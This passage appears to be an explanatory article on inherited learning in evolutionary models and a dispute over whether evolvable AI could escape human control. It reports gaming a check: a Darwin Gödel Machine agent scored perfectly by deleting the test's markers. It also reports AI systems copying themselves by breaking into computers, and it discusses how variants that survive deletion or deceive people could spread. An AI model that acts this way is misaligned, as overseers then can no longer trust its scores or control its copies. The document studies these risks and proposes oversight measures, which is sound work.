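λ combines how much individuals learn in a lifetime with how much of that learning reaches their offspring. If λ is 0.25, each generation closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The gap starts at 0.6, so the share rises by 0.15 in the first generation, from 0.2 to 0.35.

| Generation | Share nesting early | Growth lost | Typical change in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
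| 0 | 0.20 | 0.83 | −47% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | −21% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.24 | −5% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.14 | +5% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.08 | +12% |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.01 | +20% |

On a typical path, the lineage falls to 40% of its original size before it recovers. Without learning, the population can recover only if some birds already nest early in the right proportion. If 1% do, the population typically falls to about 5% before their descendants are numerous enough to reverse the decline. Lo and Zhao do not model extinction, but a small population would be far more likely to survive a fall to 40% than a fall to 5%.

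### When inherited learning is faster

Let Δ be the growth that the badly adapted birds lose at the start. Under selection alone, this is also the advantage that well-adapted birds have over them in every generation. Lo and Zhao prove that inherited learning is faster in the long run if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, Δ is 0.83, so λ would have to exceed about 0.56. At 0.25, selection alone eventually closes the gap faster. As in an earlier example where learning slowed evolution, the well-adapted birds lose their advantage as the others learn. Their ratio to the rest rises about sixfold in total and then stops, whereas under selection alone it would more than double every generation.

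But a lineage may not survive into the long run. Learning alone recovers 99% of the lost growth in nine generations. Selection alone typically takes about 14 generations if one bird in 10,000 is well adapted at the start, and five or six if one in ten is.

Lo and Zhao's own example uses a smaller change, from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6, with λ = 0.10 and one well-adapted individual in 10,000. They simulated it 200,000 times and report the average number of generations needed.

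| Growth loss remaining | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the difference between 145 and 22 generations comes from how rare well-adapted individuals are at the start. Selection takes 125 generations to reduce the loss to 10% of its initial value, but only 20 more to reduce it to 1%. Lo and Zhao's formula implies that each tenfold increase in the starting number of well-adapted individuals shortens adaptation by about 28 generations, so a population that started with 1% of them would need roughly 90. If there are none, the population can't adapt by selection, because the model has no mutation.

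The last two columns describe what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution. Before learning, an agent generates variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator keeps the one closest to the optimum. In this example, each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, from zero to half. A single variant therefore closes a quarter of the gap on average, while learning closes a tenth.

With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that every variant is an improvement. Choosing among ten variants saves only about two more generations. Real modifications are often harmful. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the new agents could no longer edit code. The ranking of search above learning is therefore close to an assumption of the model, and the size of the gain could be very different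 in practice.

Additional variants always speed up adaptation in the model, but each adds less than the one before. If generating a variant takes half the resources of a round of learning, generating just one per generation uses the fewest resources in this example. Lo and Zhao find that an agent trying to limit its resource use should search less when problems are harder, because each attempt achieves less.

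### Searching for the wrong thing

Search and learning can also move a lineage toward the wrong behaviour. In the nesting example, if an evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.5 when the best share is 0.8, the lineage improves at first, then stops at 0.5 and keeps losing 0.19 in each generation. With two offspring per successful bird, that loss exactly cancels the lineage's growth, so its numbers never recover. If the evaluator instead rewards behaviour close to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.83 to 1.36 even as the evaluator's scores improve. In both cases, generating more variants brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner.

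Selection can correct the error if some individuals have the right behaviour and never follow the evaluator. They leave more descendants and eventually take over, but this takes a long time when the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.75, well-adapted birds would need about 650 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. If every lineage follows the same evaluator, selection cannot correct the error this way.

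Lo and Zhao cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. They conclude that someone independent of the system should check its evaluation criteria, and that people should be able to reject a change before later generations inherit it.

### Separating learning from its inheritance

Lo and Zhao assume that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, instead simulated organisms that learn from immediate rewards, which do not always favour behaviour that benefits the population. The organisms live on a grid of 1,024 sites where food regrows. Each can rest, harvest food or divide. It learns which action brings the most reward given its energy, the local food supply and whether it has enough energy and space to divide.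 A newborn starts with its parent's inherited preferences plus part of what the parent learned.

Selection can act on any inherited change, even a random one, so Wu and colleagues used a control in which newborns inherited random changes instead of learned ones. In the strictest version, each change was the same size as the learned one and affected the same situations, but favoured the three actions at random. They allowed each population 512 inherited changes and counted the population as established once it filled at least 95% of the grid at five checks in a row.

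With learned changes, all 20 populations established themselves, taking an average of 2,290 sweeps. A sweep gives each site one turn on average. With random changes, 18 of 20 populations established themselves, taking an average of about 5,700 sweeps. Counting each of the two failures as 20,000 sweeps, the length of a run, raises that average to 7,160. Inheriting what parents had learned clearly saved time, but the difference between 20 and 18 successes could easily be due to chance.

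When Wu and colleagues used controls that scattered the random changes over all situations, including impossible ones, only two of 20 populations established themselves in one version and none in another. Comparing inherited learning with these controls alone would have greatly exaggerated its value.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues let populations inherit learned changes as before, but from the 512th change onwards erased some newborns' preferences among actions. These newborns still carried the inherited values and could pass them on, but had to learn for themselves which action was best. They also varied how fast the newborns learned.

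| Newborns' learning | With inherited preferences | With preferences erased |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 established, 1,390 sweeps | All died out |
| Normal | 20 of 20, 2,480 sweeps | 6 of 20, 18,280 sweeps |
| Fast | 20 of 20, 1,210 sweeps | 20 of 20, 1,610 sweeps |

Inheritance and learning could largely replace each other. Organisms that learned quickly lost little when they had to learn from scratch, while those that could not learn depended completely on what they inherited. Populations with inherited preferences did better with no learning than with normal learning, perhaps because a few misleading rewards could disturb preferences that were already good.

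In two other settings, Wu and colleagues let organisms learn but stopped all inherited change, and every population died out. Random inherited changes were enough to prevent this, so the populations needed heritable variation to survive, but it did not have to come from learning. The result also depended on how often organisms died at random. When these deaths were rarer, all 20 populations established themselves without inherited change, and when they were more common, all of them died out even with inherited change.

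The ranking could also reverse. In a setting where parents gave more of their energy to offspring, Wu and colleagues capped inherited changes at 1,024. At one strength of inheritance, none of the 20 populations with learned changes then established themselves, compared with 17 of those with random changes. In a later version of this test, populations with learned changes reproduced so quickly that they reached the cap after about 134 sweeps, while those with random changes took 724. The faster populations' preferences may have become fixed before they had learned enough.

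When Wu and colleagues allowed changes for 750 sweeps instead, populations with learned changes did better again, but they also made more than three times as many changes. Another experiment matched both the number and the size of the changes. Spreading the changes out over time let populations with learned changes fill more of the grid, but none became established. Learned changes were consistently faster when inherited change could continue without limit. Because the rules of this environment never changed, the experiment shows how inheritance helps a population establish itself, not how it helps one recover from a change.

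### When parents learn the wrong lesson

In Lo and Zhao's model, birds learn the long-run probability of a warm spring, which no bird could learn from a single season. Only early nesters reproduce in a warm spring. If they taught all their offspring to nest early, the next cold spring would end the lineage. The model assumes a learning rule that avoids this overreaction.

The model also includes only one change in conditions. Its formulas give a different result when conditions keep reversing. The next table shows the average growth lost per generation when the probability of a warm spring alternates between 0.2 and 0.8.

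| Conditions reverse every | Fixed share of 0.5 | Inherited learning, λ = 0.25 | Inherited learning, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 5 generations | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10 generations | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

When conditions reverse every generation, offspring inherit preparation for the wrong conditions, and more effective learning makes the mismatch worse. A lineage that never learns but keeps to a compromise between the two conditions does better. When each set of conditions lasts for ten generations, inherited learning does better than the compromise, and it works best when learning is fast.

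Simulated robots show the same reversal. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved the bodies of soft robots, each of which had 50 attempts to learn to move. In some populations, offspring started with the movements their parents had learned, and in others with a slightly mutated version of the settings their parents were born with. On rough ground, inherited learning helped no matter how much the terrain changed between generations, because a good way of walking over one set of bumps also worked on another.

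The team then put the robots on flat ground and reversed the direction they had to travel each generation. Inherited learning now did worse, because a robot that started out moving left lost ground when it had to go right. Adding a sensor that indicated the required direction restored the advantage. When combined with inheritance, one of the two learning methods performed worst of all the combinations without the sensor and best with it.

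With the sensor, offspring inherited a way of responding to a cue instead of a fixed direction. This is a useful reaction norm, to use the term applied to water fleas. In Xia and colleagues' tests on coding agents, inherited rules with triggers had a similar advantage over ready-made corrections. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that inherited learning loses only when the old and new conditions require conflicting behaviour and the robots cannot detect which they are in.

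This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Sasaki and Tokoro (1999), in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments*, simulated individuals that had to tell food from poison while the rules changed, so what one generation learned to eat could poison the next. Populations adapted better when individuals passed on less of their learning, and best when they passed on none. By contrast, *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) reports on robots moving between kinds of terrain, where old skills remain partly useful. Inherited learning helped robots keep their performance when difficult terrain became easy, but helped less when easy terrain became difficult.

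Inheriting what parents learned can be a disadvantage even when the environment is stable. Suppose a solution improves only if four settings all switch from 0 to 1, and switching fewer makes it worse. An individual born with two of the settings at 1 may learn to switch them back to 0, because that improves its score. If its offspring inherit what it learned, those two changes are lost. If they instead inherit the settings it was born with, a later mutation can switch a third to 1, and learning can then find the fourth.

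Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, prove that this makes a large difference on problems made up of many such blocks. For blocks of four, the number of rounds needed grows with the fourth power of the problem's size if learning is inherited, but only with its square if it is not. The advantage of not inheriting learning is smaller once they count the computation spent on learning, and it disappears for blocks of two or three. They also used both methods to search networks for the largest group of points with no direct links between them. On one set of large networks, the groups averaged 42.1 points when learning was not inherited, 37.8 when it was, and 30.7 without learning. On another kind of network problem, inheriting learning made almost no difference.

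### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems may soon evolve in ways that people cannot control. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect such systems to evolve faster than organisms because they could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Lo and Zhao's model adds the same two mechanisms to selection.

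The argument that people could lose control of AI systems is that any imperfect control over reproduction favours systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Speed alone would not take control away from people. If operators delete 99% of unauthorised copies, a variant that survives deletion 2% of the time instead of 1% leaves twice as many copies as the rest. Müller and colleagues add that breeding made farm animals easier to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them better at deceiving people and escaping.

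The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS that they had overstated how close this danger is. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles domestication, because people choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that everything depends on what selection favours and who controls reproduction. On this view, faster inheritance would give breeders what they want sooner. Boudry does not dispute that systems reproducing and competing without supervision could be very dangerous.

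Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), answer that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If a million copies of the system then each run once a day, the failure occurs about 100 times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without understanding the genes behind it, though he accepts that this carries some risk. But no breeder could release a million identical dogs at once, which weakens the comparison.

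They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a system capable of deception could gain influence over people and use that influence to start reproducing with heritable variation. Boudry replies that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, while a deployed language model doesn't get copied more by deceiving anyone. That is a good reason not to assume that models have evolved a drive to survive. But selection can still spread misleading behaviour that earns better scores, as with the agent that removed the markers from its own test, and such behaviour could become common while people still controlled every copy.

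Müller and colleagues point to AI systems that have already copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. Evolution also needs variation, and exact copies do not vary. Inherited prompts, tools and fine-tuned weights are more plausible sources of useful variation than the random weight changes that Hintze tested.

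Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but Müller and colleagues also want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. They argue that when society could collapse, regulators should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that he attributes to excessive caution about nuclear power. He makes an exception for catastrophic, irreversible risks, so they disagree mainly about how likely uncontrolled evolution is.

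Records of which AI systems descend from which could help settle that. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, produce variation, come under selection and reach outside resources. They want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and other parts that later versions inherit.

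With such records, investigators could compare how many copies each variant leaves with what its operators intended. If variants spread only when people choose them, Boudry's description fits. If rejected variants keep multiplying, and inherited differences explain which multiply fastest, an ecosystem scenario has begun. The scaffold-evolving systems already have inheritance, variation and selection, but people start each search and choose the tests.

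Researchers would need a different test for the claim that selecting for ability weakens control, and they could run it before any system escapes. They could save successive generations selected only for task performance, give them all the same shutdown and deception tests, and compare them with generations selected at random. If controllability declined steadily under selection for performance but not under random selection, that would support Müller and colleagues, even if people had approved every copy.
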